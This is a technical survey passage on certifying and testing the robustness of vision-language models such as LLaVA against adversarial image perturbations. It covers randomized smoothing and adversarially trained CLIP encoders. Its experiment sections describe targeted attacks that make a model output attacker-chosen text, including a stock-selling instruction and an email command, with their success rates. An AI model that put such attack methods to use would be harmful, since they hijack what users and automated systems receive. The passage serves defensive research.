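A stronger attack can overturn any of the test results described so far. A mathematical certificate avoids that problem by proving that no change below a stated size can alter a model's output, whatever method the attacker uses. Researchers have such certificates for image classifiers, and several groups have tried to extend them to models that write text.

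### Certifying a label by vote

The leading method for large classifiers is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a firm footing. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the image shorter than

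$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can alter the winning label. R is the certified radius. It limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

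The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of points, and the noisy copies of the attacked image form the same cloud, shifted by the attacker's change δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, and a label that wins easily in one can't lose in the other. For two classes, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would suffer most from the shift. Its boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ, and it still gives the correct label to attacked copies with probability

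$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The argument assumes nothing about the network. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p₁ and p₂ alone.

In practice the defender has to estimate p₁. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They set p₂ to 1 − p₁, and the procedure abstains if the lower bound on p₁ is not above one half. The number of copies also limits the radius, which can't exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 get the same label. Adding more noise raises that limit but makes the images harder to recognise, as the table shows for ImageNet.

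| Noise level σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified radius | Images correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small compared with the changes that the usual attacks make. If an attacker shifts each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255, the change has a Euclidean length of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1, which is twice the largest radius in the table.

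### Why an exact sentence rarely wins the vote

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that randomized smoothing becomes essentially useless for a captioning model if we treat each possible output as a class, because the number of classes grows exponentially with the length of the output. For example, "A dog on a lawn" and "A dog on the lawn" would compete as separate classes.

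Suppose that each token of a 20-token caption survives the noise with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The whole caption then survives with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For a 100-token answer, the probability is 0.6%. For the whole output to survive more than half the time, each token would need a survival probability of at least 96.6% in the caption and 99.3% in the answer. The theorem requires only that p₁ exceed p₂, so a caption with 36% of the vote could still get a small certified radius if the defender could show that every other wording was much rarer. The standard procedure doesn't attempt this and would abstain.

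### Voting on words or on meanings

One remedy is to vote on each word separately. Olivier and Raj did something similar in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021). They transcribed several noisy copies of a recording and combined the transcripts with ROVER, an existing tool that aligns them and takes a vote at each position.

In the caption example, suppose the words are chosen by a separate vote at each position. If every winning word has a probability of at least 0.95, each position has a certified radius of at least 1.64σ. The same radius then covers all 20 words at once, although only 36% of the individual captions match the combined one. This calculation requires fixed positions. If noise adds or removes a word, every later word shifts, and the alignment of one caption depends on the others. The theorem for a single label doesn't cover this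 alignment. The combined caption may also be one that the model never generated.

The other remedy is to group outputs and vote on the groups. Seferis and colleagues describe three ways to group outputs. A second language model can judge each answer harmful or harmless, a robot controller can map each answer to one of a fixed set of actions, or a judge can group answers by meaning. In each case, the multimodal model and the grouping step together act as a classifier, so the original theorem applies to the combined system.

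The judge will sometimes be wrong. If it mislabels a fraction e of answers in both directions, and q is a lower bound on the share of answers it puts in the winning group, then the true share is at least

$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

Seferis and colleagues also proved that, if q is above one half and e is below it, q itself is a safe lower bound even when e is unknown. Both results assume two groups and equal error rates in each direction, but a safety judge's error rates may be unequal. Suppose 60% of the noisy answers are harmful, and the judge calls 30% of those harmless but never mislabels a harmless answer. It will call 58% of all the answers harmless, so "harmless" will win the vote although most answers are harmful. The certificate will still be valid for the judge's verdict, even though that verdict is wrong.

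Even a correct verdict applies only to the majority of noisy answers, while the user reads just one. If σ = 0.5 and a model's answers are harmless in 99% of noisy copies, the certified radius is 1.16. For a change half that long, the worst-case formula allows up to 12% of the answers to be harmful, and this share approaches one half as the change approaches the full radius.

Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6 at σ = 0.5, with Gemma 2 as the judge. They kept each harmful request fixed and added noise to the picture. Processing 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors and gave about half the average certified radius of 10,000 copies. This makes certification practical for some uses, but at this noise level, even when all 10,000 copies receive the same verdict, the certified radius is only 1.6. That is about the length of a change of 1/255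 to every colour value in a 224 × 224 image. For at least one request, the method certified nothing because the model mostly complied.

Grouping captions by meaning comes closest to certifying them, but it requires each caption to belong clearly to one group. A judge might accept "a pet on a sofa" as equivalent to both "a dog on a sofa" and "a cat on a sofa", but not accept those two as equivalent to each other. The grouping then depends on which caption the model wrote first.

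### When the attacker can change the prompt too

All the certificates above assume that the prompt's text is fixed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothing to an attacker who changes the image and also adds tokens to the text. The paper applies the method to LLaVA-Guard, a model that decides whether a picture and its text together break a safety policy. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces some of the tokens where an attacker could have added text.

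Separate certificates for the image and the text don't guarantee that the correct decision survives changes to both. Each assumes that the other input is unchanged, so each can allow a change that uses up the whole margin by which the correct decision wins. Two changes that are harmless alone may therefore reverse the decision together. Delattre and colleagues instead calculated the worst case over both inputs at once, and proved that the noise in the image makes this calculation simpler than the one for text alone.

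They tested the method on memes whose picture and text were each acceptable but whose combination was not. Averaged over 100 examples that at least one of the compared methods could certify, the joint method tolerated an image change of length 3.76 together with one added token. Smoothing the image alone gave 3.99. These radii look far better than those for ordinary classifiers, but the main reason is a different voting rule. The filter flags an item if the probability of an "unsafe" verdict on a noisy copy exceeds 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, instead of one half. For a threshold τ, the radius for image changes is

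$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$$

where p is the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. At σ = 1, lowering the threshold from one half to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ adds 3.9 to the radius. With the 10,000 copies and 99% confidence that Delattre and colleagues used, four "unsafe" verdicts are enough to flag an item.

Such a rule may suit a filter for which a missed violation is much worse than a false alarm, but it guarantees only that flagged items stay flagged, so an attacker could still try to get harmless items blocked. Certification took about 500 seconds per item. The average certified budget fell to a third of a token when the attacker could replace any token rather than only add some at the end, because changing one or two words often reverses the decision. The method also certifies only a yes-or-no decision about the input, not a generated caption or answer.

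### Guarantees about the features

A different approach is to certify the encoder and leave the text aside. Schlarmann and colleagues proved a simple bound of this kind for CLIP. If u and v are two image vectors and w is the vector of a sentence, then

$$|\cos(u,w) - \cos(v,w)| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|u-v\|_2}{\max(\|u\|_2, \|v\|_2)}$$

They stated the inequality for one image passed through two encoders, the original CLIP and their adversarially trained version. Their aim was to show that a small change in the vectors preserves CLIP's performance as a classifier. But the inequality holds for any vectors, so u can also be the clean image's vector and v the attacked image's.

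Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 to "a photo of a cat". An attack could lower the first and raise the second, so the label is safe only if each changes by less than 0.025. The bound guarantees this only if the image vector moves by less than 1.25% of its length, but it doesn't limit how far an attack can move the vector. Adversarial training reduces that movement in practice but doesn't guarantee a worst-case limit. The bound also applies only to similarity, which a language decoder doesn't use as input.

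Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, supply a limit on the movement. They average the encoder's output over many noisy copies of the image. Let s be the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For any attack of length at most ε, the cosine similarity between the averaged features of the attacked image and the original features is at least

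$$2\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(s) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

CLIP's features vary too much under noise for this to guarantee much. At σ = 0.5, the average radius within which the similarity stays above 0.5 was only 0.101. Adding a small trained denoiser before the encoder and a correction network after it raised the radius to 0.455.

Xia and colleagues then converted the guarantee about features into guarantees about two tasks. With CLIP at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.82 for assigning labels from 50 ImageNet classes. It was 0.035 for picking the right caption for a COCO photograph from a pool of candidates, which is still easier than writing a caption. The radius was smaller for captions mainly because competing captions lie much closer together than competing classes.

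They thought certifying generated text would be too difficult and take too much computation, so they tested LLaVA by attacking it. They used eight noisy copies at σ = 0.25, where CLIP's average certified radius was 0.267, and attacks at 16/255. On a 224 × 224 image, changing every pixel value by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 24, roughly 90 times that radius. The certificate therefore does not support the good results they report, which are evidence only about the particular attacks they tested.

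### Fu and colleagues' recovery theorem

DiffCAP, a purifier built for multimodal models, adds noise to an image until its CLIP features stop changing much, then denoises it. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) support the method with two theorems in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*. Theorem 1 states that, after enough noise, the most likely label of an attacked image is the original one.

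The proof applies randomized smoothing to the noise that a diffusion model adds. As in DiffPure, the noising step at diffusion time t multiplies the image by √α(t) and the noise by √(1 − α(t)). Assuming that the classifier ignores overall brightness, this is equivalent to keeping the image at full strength and adding noise of size

$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)}}, \qquad \alpha(t) = \exp\left(-0.1\,t - 9.95\,t^2\right)$$

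where the numbers come from DiffCAP's noise settings. Substituting σ(t) into the formula for the certified radius shows how much noise a given attack requires. DiffPure used a time of 0.075 against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The table compares that time with the time the theorem requires for the full 4/255 perturbation, taking p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1.

| | DiffPure's time | Time needed for 4/255 |
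|---|---|---|
| Diffusion time t | 0.075 | 0.56 |
| Equivalent noise σ(t) | 0.26 | 4.75 |
| Certified radius | 0.33 | 6.1 |

A radius of 0.33 covers a change of about a fifth of one colour step if the attacker spreads it evenly over the image. DiffCAP usually stops well before time 0.075. Fu and colleagues report about two-thirds fewer steps than DiffPure, and stopping at time 0.025 would give a radius of only 0.12. More favourable probabilities wouldn't close the gap, because certifying a change of length 6.1 at time 0.075 would require the chance of a wrong label on a noisy copy to be below about one in 10¹²⁴.

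Using the longer time does not solve the problem either. At t = 0.56, the noise is nearly five times the full range from black to white, and no ordinary classifier would still give the right label 90% of the time. Yet the theorem assumes that the original label keeps its lead at every time up to t = 1, where the noise is about 150 times that range. For this attack, DiffCAP's settings also violate a condition in the printed theorem, although they satisfy a weaker condition that is enough for the proof.

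Another mismatch is that the theorem concerns the winner of a vote over many noisy copies at a fixed noise level, while DiffCAP denoises only one copy. DiffCAP also chooses the noise level based on the image, which lets the attacker influence the choice. A defender could instead fix the level, denoise thousands of copies and vote on the answers, but at DiffCAP's speed of about 1.1 seconds per image, 10,000 copies would take about three hours.

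DiffCAP has worked in experiments, possibly because real perturbations are far more fragile under noise than the worst case a certificate has to allow for. But its guarantee does not cover those results, so the case for it rests on the experiments.

### Are stable features necessary or sufficient?

Theorem 2 assumes that the encoder responds smoothly once the noise has passed the level in Theorem 1, and shows that the expected change in the encoder's features between neighbouring noise levels then shrinks. Fu and colleagues argue that text depends on these features, so a provable recovery region is "a necessary condition for robust generation".

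A model can be robust even if no one can prove it, and its text can stay the same while its features move if the decoder is insensitive to the movement. Xia and colleagues' results show that labels can also stay the same while features move. With CLIP, they certified labels at an average radius of 0.82 but feature similarity at only 0.455, because many shifts in the features don't cross a boundary between classes.

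Stable features aren't enough to guarantee correct text either. An encoder that returned the same vector for every picture would be perfectly stable but useless. Features also change little from one noise level to the next when noise has erased almost all of the picture, so stability doesn't show that the object has survived. In Xia and colleagues' attack tests, higher similarity between clean and attacked features didn't always mean better captions. In LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder, one attack left an average cosine similarity of 0.674, but the share of acceptable captions fell from 76% to 21%. With the original encoder and their smoothing, the same attack left a lower similarity of 0.587, but 65% of captions were acceptable.

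A sufficient condition has to include the decoder. Suppose the decoder always picks the token with the highest score. At step t, let m_t be the chosen token's lead over the runner-up on the clean image, and let K_t be the fastest rate at which any token's score can change as the features move. If an attack moves the full set of patch features by a distance ρ, each score changes by at most K_tρ, and the lead shrinks by at most 2K_tρ. The text therefore stays exactly the same if

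$$\rho < \min_{t}\, \frac{m_t}{2K_t}$$

The first token doesn't change, so the decoder begins the second step with the same preceding text, and the same argument applies to each later token. Under this condition, small disturbances don't build up over the sentence.

This condition is hard to meet. The defender needs a proven limit on the movement of every patch vector, while Xia and colleagues certified a single vector for the whole image. The defender also needs a useful bound on K_t for a decoder with billions of parameters. The token with the smallest lead then limits the permitted movement for the whole sentence. If nineteen tokens lead by 5 points and one leads by 0.1, perhaps because "a" and "the" fit equally well, the permitted movement is one-fiftieth of what the other nineteen would allow, assuming K_t is the same throughout. Accepting either article would remove that obstacle but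 break the proof. The next step could begin from different text, so the defender would have to check every acceptable continuation. Voting on a narrower question, such as whether the caption mentions a dog, avoids this problem, but the resulting certificate doesn't protect the dog's colour or anything else in the caption.

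## Experiments that swap in a robust image encoder

No robustness certificate covers generated captions, so researchers have to use attacks to test whether classifier defences also protect text-generating models. In the simplest experiment, they swap an adversarially trained CLIP encoder into LLaVA or OpenFlamingo, leave the projector and decoder unchanged, and run white-box attacks on the complete model.

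These experiments change only the encoder, so any difference in scores comes from the encoders. A robust encoder can affect the scores in two ways. Its features may move less under attack, which is the aim of its training. They may also fit the projector and decoder less well than the original features did, which makes the text worse even without an attack. Clean scores measure only this mismatch, while scores under attack reflect both effects.

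### TeCoA and FARE

Most of this work builds on two training methods. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats CLIP as a classifier. It attacks ImageNet photographs so that they no longer match their class names, then adjusts the image encoder until they match again. If w_k is the text vector for "A photo of" class k, and y is the correct class, the loss for an image x is

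$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,w_y)}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,w_k)}}$$

In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which uses neither labels nor text. It compares the attacked image's features with those that the original encoder, φ_org, produces for the clean image:

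$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The attacker can leave the image unchanged (δ = 0), so this loss is at least the distance between the new and old features of the clean image. Lowering it therefore keeps the new features of both the attacked and the clean image close to the old clean features, which the decoder was trained to use.

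Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons why TeCoA is poorly suited to a decoder. First, it trains only on the match between images and ImageNet's class names, so the features may change in any way that preserves those matches, even if the decoder loses other details it needs. Second, its loss uses cosine similarity, which depends on a vector's direction, not its length. If training doubled the length of one image's vector and halved another's, the loss would stay the same. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the vectors at their full length, so their decoders would receive distorted input. Retraining the projector could correct the lengths, but the defence would then no longer be a simple swap.

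The distortion is large. On 500 ImageNet images, an attack at 4/255 moved the original encoder's features by an average squared distance of 903.8. The features of TeCoA⁴ (a superscript gives an encoder's training budget in 255ths) were 292.7 away from the original ones before any attack and 335.0 away under attack. For FARE⁴, the distances were 47.6 and 81.9.

FARE's loss uses only CLIP's pooled vector, although LLaVA's decoder takes the patch vectors as input. In early experiments, Schlarmann and colleagues added the patch vectors to the loss, but this took more memory and computation and brought no improvement. Training that stabilises the pooled vector evidently stabilises the patch vectors too, at least in part.

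### Captions and answers under attack

Schlarmann and colleagues trained each encoder for two passes over ImageNet, using ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. FARE outperformed a version of TeCoA that they trained themselves, which was stronger than the published one. On a smaller CLIP model trained at 1/255, their version classified 53.2% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, compared with 35.8% for the published version.

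They then ran the ensemble attack on 500 images per task. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with CIDEr scores for COCO and accuracy for the two sets of questions.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| TeCoA² | 98.4 | 30.3 | 24.1% | 8.8% | 66.9% | 21.8% |
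| FARE² | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9% | 9.1% | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 35.3 | 20.7% | 9.3% | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6% | 10.9% | 68.3% | 30.5% |

Robust encoders helped even though the decoder had no adversarial training. But the best caption score under attack, 40.9, is about a third of the undefended model's score on clean images. OpenFlamingo followed the same pattern. With FARE⁴, its COCO score under attack at 4/255 rose from 1.1 to 22.8, while its clean score fell from 79.7 to 74.1.

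On clean inputs, accuracy fell most on questions about writing in images. LLaVA lost a quarter of its accuracy on TextVQA with FARE⁴ and 44% with TeCoA⁴, compared with 8% and 15% on the more general questions of VQAv2. The gap may arise because adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to small differences, such as the strokes that distinguish one letter from another. Training on photographs of objects also does little to make the encoder preserve information about writing.

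The swap also made LLaVA worse at judging which objects are in a picture. POPE tests for hallucination by asking whether a named object is present. Its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. On clean images, LLaVA scored 84.5 with the original encoder, 76.3 with FARE⁴ and 72.2 with TeCoA⁴. If half of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7. FARE⁴ keeps about half of the original encoder's lead over that score, and TeCoA⁴ keeps less than a third.

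On illustrated science questions, accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE⁴ and to 59.9% with TeCoA⁴. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude from this that FARE does not harm the model's reasoning. But each question comes with a written explanation of the concept it tests, so the model may be able to answer many with little help from the picture.

Wang and colleagues repeated the untargeted tests on a different random sample of images. LLaVA's COCO scores at 4/255 were 52.8 with FARE⁴ and 41.1 with TeCoA⁴. Both were higher than on the earlier sample, and FARE⁴ again scored higher than TeCoA⁴.

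### Targeted attacks, and a larger budget

Results against targeted attacks looked much better. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six target sentences, using 25 images for each sentence and 10,000 steps of APGD. At 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 cases with the original encoder and in none with TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴. With the encoders trained at 2/255, it succeeded five times for TeCoA² and three times for FARE². Because each encoder was tested on only 150 cases, the true success rate against TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ could still be as high as about 2%.

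One photograph in this test showed a skier in a red jacket, and the target sentence was an instruction to sell stocks because markets were crashing. With FARE⁴, LLaVA described the attacked photograph as "A man is standing in front of a computer screen", and with TeCoA⁴ it gave almost the same caption. The attack failed under the exact-match rule, but it removed the skier and the snow from the caption.

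Wang and colleagues later raised the budget to 16/255, four times the budget used to train the robust encoders. They used the same six sentences, ten images for each and 5,000 steps. The attack succeeded 65.0% of the time against FARE⁴ and 26.7% against TeCoA⁴, compared with 100% against the original encoder. For FARE⁴, the rate was lowest for a command to send an email (20%) and highest for the sentence about stocks and for a web address (90% each). The 0% at 4/255 therefore means that the attacker needs a larger change, which a person is more likely to notice. This gives some protection when a user looks at the image first, but little when an automated system processes images that nobody checks.

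TeCoA⁴ held up better here, which is surprising because it gives worse captions. LLaVA may rely less on the image with this encoder, as Wang and colleagues suspect, but it must still use the image to some extent, because its captions at 16/255 had an average CIDEr score of 21.9, compared with 8.0 for FARE⁴. The scores could also fit a second explanation, that training on class names leaves fewer directions in which the features can move, so they carry less detail for the decoder and give the attacker less control.

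### What the successors change

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. They argue that squared distance works badly in spaces with many dimensions and favours similarity between pixels over similarity in meaning. The point about pixels seems misplaced, because FARE compares feature vectors. For an image x and its attacked version x′, their loss is

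$$L_{\text{Sim}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(\phi(x'),\,\text{sg}(\phi(x))\big) + \cos\big(\phi(x),\,\text{sg}(\phi(x'))\big)\Big]$$

where sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats that vector as a constant. Without this precaution, the encoder could reach a perfect score by returning the same vector for every image. FARE avoids the problem because its target comes from the original encoder and never moves. In Sim-CLIP both vectors come from the encoder in training, so the loss doesn't tie the features to those that LLaVA's projector expects, and it leaves their length free, as TeCoA's does.

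If Schlarmann and colleagues are right, such an encoder should fit a frozen decoder badly. Yet Hossain and Imteaj report that LLaVA scores 122.3 on clean COCO images with Sim-CLIP⁴, slightly above the 121.9 it scores with the original encoder. The training is short and uses a low learning rate, which may keep the features near their starting point even if the loss does not. But FARE⁴ also lowered the clean score by only 2.5 points in this test, compared with 13.1 in Schlarmann and colleagues' test and 14.9 in Wang and colleagues', so the result needs repeating.

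Their scores under attack are even harder to compare. At 4/255, Sim-CLIP⁴ scored 90.3 and FARE⁴ 83.5, about twice what FARE⁴ scored under the ensemble attack. On OpenFlamingo, Hossain and Imteaj report 67.9 for FARE⁴ at 2/255, exactly what Schlarmann and colleagues measured with the older single attack before the ensemble lowered it to 30.4. Sim-CLIP's lead over FARE was therefore probably measured under an attack about as strong as the older one, and it might not hold under the ensemble.

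Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, put a language decoder behind the encoder during training. They used TinyLLaVA, which joins CLIP's encoder to a language model of only 450 million parameters, and updated the encoder alone. Each step works as follows:

1. Run a feature attack on an unlabelled image x to get an attacked version x′.
2. Ask the model what each version shows. Its answer for the clean image becomes the preferred text, y_w, and its answer for the attacked image becomes the rejected text, y_l.
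3. Update the encoder so that y_w becomes more likely for the clean image and y_l less likely for the attacked one.
4. In the same update, make y_w more likely for the attacked image too.

Step 3 borrows a loss from preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers:

$$L_P = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,p)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x',p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x',p)}\right)$$

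Here π_θ is the probability the model assigns to a text given an image and the prompt p, and π_ref is the same probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues found that this loss preserves clean performance but adds little robustness. The robustness comes mainly from step 4, which is ordinary adversarial training on text that uses a feature attack.

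They then moved the encoder into the full-size LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. They report better results than TeCoA and FARE on both clean and attacked images, which suggests that an encoder can learn robustness through one decoder and keep it with another. One example uses a photograph of a sandwich with french fries. Under an untargeted attack, LLaVA with the original encoder described a man on a skateboard. With FARE it wrote "A plate of food", and with AdPO it described a plate with a sandwich, fries and a salad. The AdPO caption has the most correct detail, although none of the captions for the clean photograph mentions a salad.

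Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, kept FARE's loss and added fuller text. Their method, QT-AFT, has a separate multimodal model describe every ImageNet picture in about 50 words. If t is the description of image x, ψ is CLIP's text encoder, τ is a scaling constant and t_j runs over the descriptions of all the images in the batch, the loss is

$$L_{\text{QT}} = \|\phi(x')-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_j))/\tau}}$$

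The attacker tries to raise this loss, while the encoder is trained to lower it. Waseda and colleagues found that an image's similarity to its description fell from 0.313 before an attack to 0.203 under TeCoA's attacks, 0.157 under FARE's and 0.091 under their own, so their encoder trains on images that have lost more of the described content. The wording of the descriptions also affected accuracy. The smaller of the two CLIP encoders they trained classified 25.8% of attacked images correctly, on average over 16 datasets that it had not trained on. This fell to 24.3% when they removed adjectives and adverbs from the descriptions, and to 23.3% when they used class names instead.

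*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAF, which trains CLIP's text encoder so that a sentence with a changed character keeps nearly the same vector as the original. To find a harmful typo quickly, LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions, picks the position where the space does the most damage, then tries 50 random characters there. This training raised accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 44.5% to 63.2% when one character was changed.

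This can help systems that use CLIP's text encoder, such as image search and image generators. It doesn't protect LLaVA, which leaves out that encoder and passes the prompt directly to the language decoder. In *TIMA*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues also adjust CLIP's text vectors, along with the image encoder, to make CLIP a more robust classifier. LLaVA wouldn't keep any gain that came from the text vectors.

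Abad Rocamora and colleagues also applied FARE to larger image encoders. At 2/255, ImageNet accuracy was 47.6% for the encoder size that LLaVA uses, 48.4% for the next size up and 41.8% for the largest, which they trained with smaller batches.

### Does a robust classifier make a robust captioner?

Many of these methods report their main results on classification, because attacking a classifier takes much less compute than attacking a model with billions of parameters. Those results are a useful guide to generated text only if encoders rank the same way in both tests. Schlarmann and colleagues ran both tests on the same encoders. The table compares the results at 4/255, and the last column divides each COCO score under attack by the clean score.

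| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on 13 other datasets | LLaVA's COCO score | Share of clean COCO score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0% | 0% | 3.1 | 3% |
| TeCoA² | 37.3% | 27.0% | 30.3 | 31% |
| FARE² | 16.6% | 20.5% | 31.0 | 28% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 44.3% | 31.9% | 35.3 | 40% |
| FARE⁴ | 33.3% | 32.4% | 40.9 | 40% |

Classification tests distinguish defended encoders from undefended ones, but ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of caption quality among the four robust encoders. The encoder with higher ImageNet accuracy gives better captions in only three of the six possible pairs. TeCoA⁴ scores 11 points higher than FARE⁴ on ImageNet but gives worse captions both with and without an attack. TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels, so testing on ImageNet gives it an advantage.

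Accuracy on the other 13 datasets predicts the better captioner in five of the six pairs. The exception is TeCoA² and FARE², which are 6.5 points apart as classifiers but almost level as captioners. The last column helps to explain this. FARE² keeps a slightly smaller share of its caption quality under attack, as its classification results would suggest, but its clean score is higher because its features fit the decoder better. TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ keep the same share, so FARE⁴'s lead in captions under attack comes from its better clean captions.

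Four encoders from one laboratory are too few to establish a rule, and other results fit it less well. On VQAv2, TeCoA⁴ keeps 50% of its clean accuracy and FARE⁴ keeps 45%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the two nearly tie as classifiers, averaging 23.3% and 23.8% over nine datasets outside the ImageNet family, but FARE⁴ keeps 49% of its caption score and TeCoA⁴ keeps 44%.

QT-AFT comes from a different group, Waseda and colleagues. With the smaller CLIP encoder, it beat FARE by 3.4 points in average accuracy under attack, but inside LLaVA they found it no better than FARE. Its COCO score under attack was 39.2, compared with 42.1 for FARE and 34.5 for TeCoA. It was also behind FARE on TextVQA and only half a point ahead on VQAv2. They expect retraining the projector to help, because their loss keeps the features less close to the original ones. However, the clean COCO scores were almost equal,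 at 105.8 for QT-AFT and 106.0 for FARE, and so show no sign of a poor fit between encoder and projector.

LLaVA needs the larger CLIP encoder, and at that size QT-AFT's classification results are less clear. Its accuracy under attack averaged 24.7% over 12 datasets, compared with 25.5% for FARE, but without the PCAM dataset QT-AFT leads by 24.3% to 23.5%. The task in PCAM is to decide whether a tissue sample contains cancer, so guessing is right about half of the time. FARE scored 48.0% on PCAM both with and without an attack, which suggests that it gives nearly every image the same answer. QT-AFT scored 60.7% on clean images and 28.4% under attack. An encoder that has stopped responding to the image can therefore appear robust in classification too, and an average over many datasets can hide this.

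## Experiments that retrain the whole model against attacks

A swapped-in encoder has to produce features that suit a projector and decoder trained for ordinary CLIP. Retraining LLaVA around the new encoder removes that requirement and lets developers attack the complete model during training. Wang and colleagues did both in *Double Visual Defense*, and Malik and colleagues followed in June 2026 with a wider comparison of encoders. Both groups got much better captions under attack than FARE gives. But most of the improvement came from adversarial training on billions of images before LLaVA's training began, and adversarial training of LLaVA failed when it started from ordinary CLIP.

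### Attacking the answer during training

Both studies combine the min-max formula with the loss used in output attacks. For an image x, a prompt p and an answer y of T tokens, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x+\delta, p)\right]$$

Suppose a training example consists of an image of a street with two traffic lights, the question "How many traffic lights are there?" and the answer "Two". The inner step is an untargeted output attack, which changes the pixels to make "Two" less likely. The outer step then adjusts the model's weights to make "Two" more likely for the changed image.

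Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole model, so training with three attack steps takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training. The attack uses the encoder's gradients even when the encoder is frozen, because freezing only stops its weights from changing.

Both studies normally attack the images only in the second of LLaVA's two training stages. They adjust the decoder with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the billions of original weights unchanged.

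| Part | Stage 1 (images with captions) | Stage 2 (instructions with answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Frozen | Frozen in Malik and colleagues' main version, slowly updated in Wang and colleagues' |
| Projector | Updated | Updated |
| Decoder | Frozen | Updated through LoRA |

### Double Visual Defense

Wang and colleagues trained a new image encoder, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. As in ordinary CLIP training, the encoder has to match each image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch, but here an attacker first changes the image to spoil the match. If φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, c_i the caption of image x_i and τ a scaling constant, the loss for one image is

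$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta),\,\psi(c_i))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta),\,\psi(c_k))/\tau}}$$

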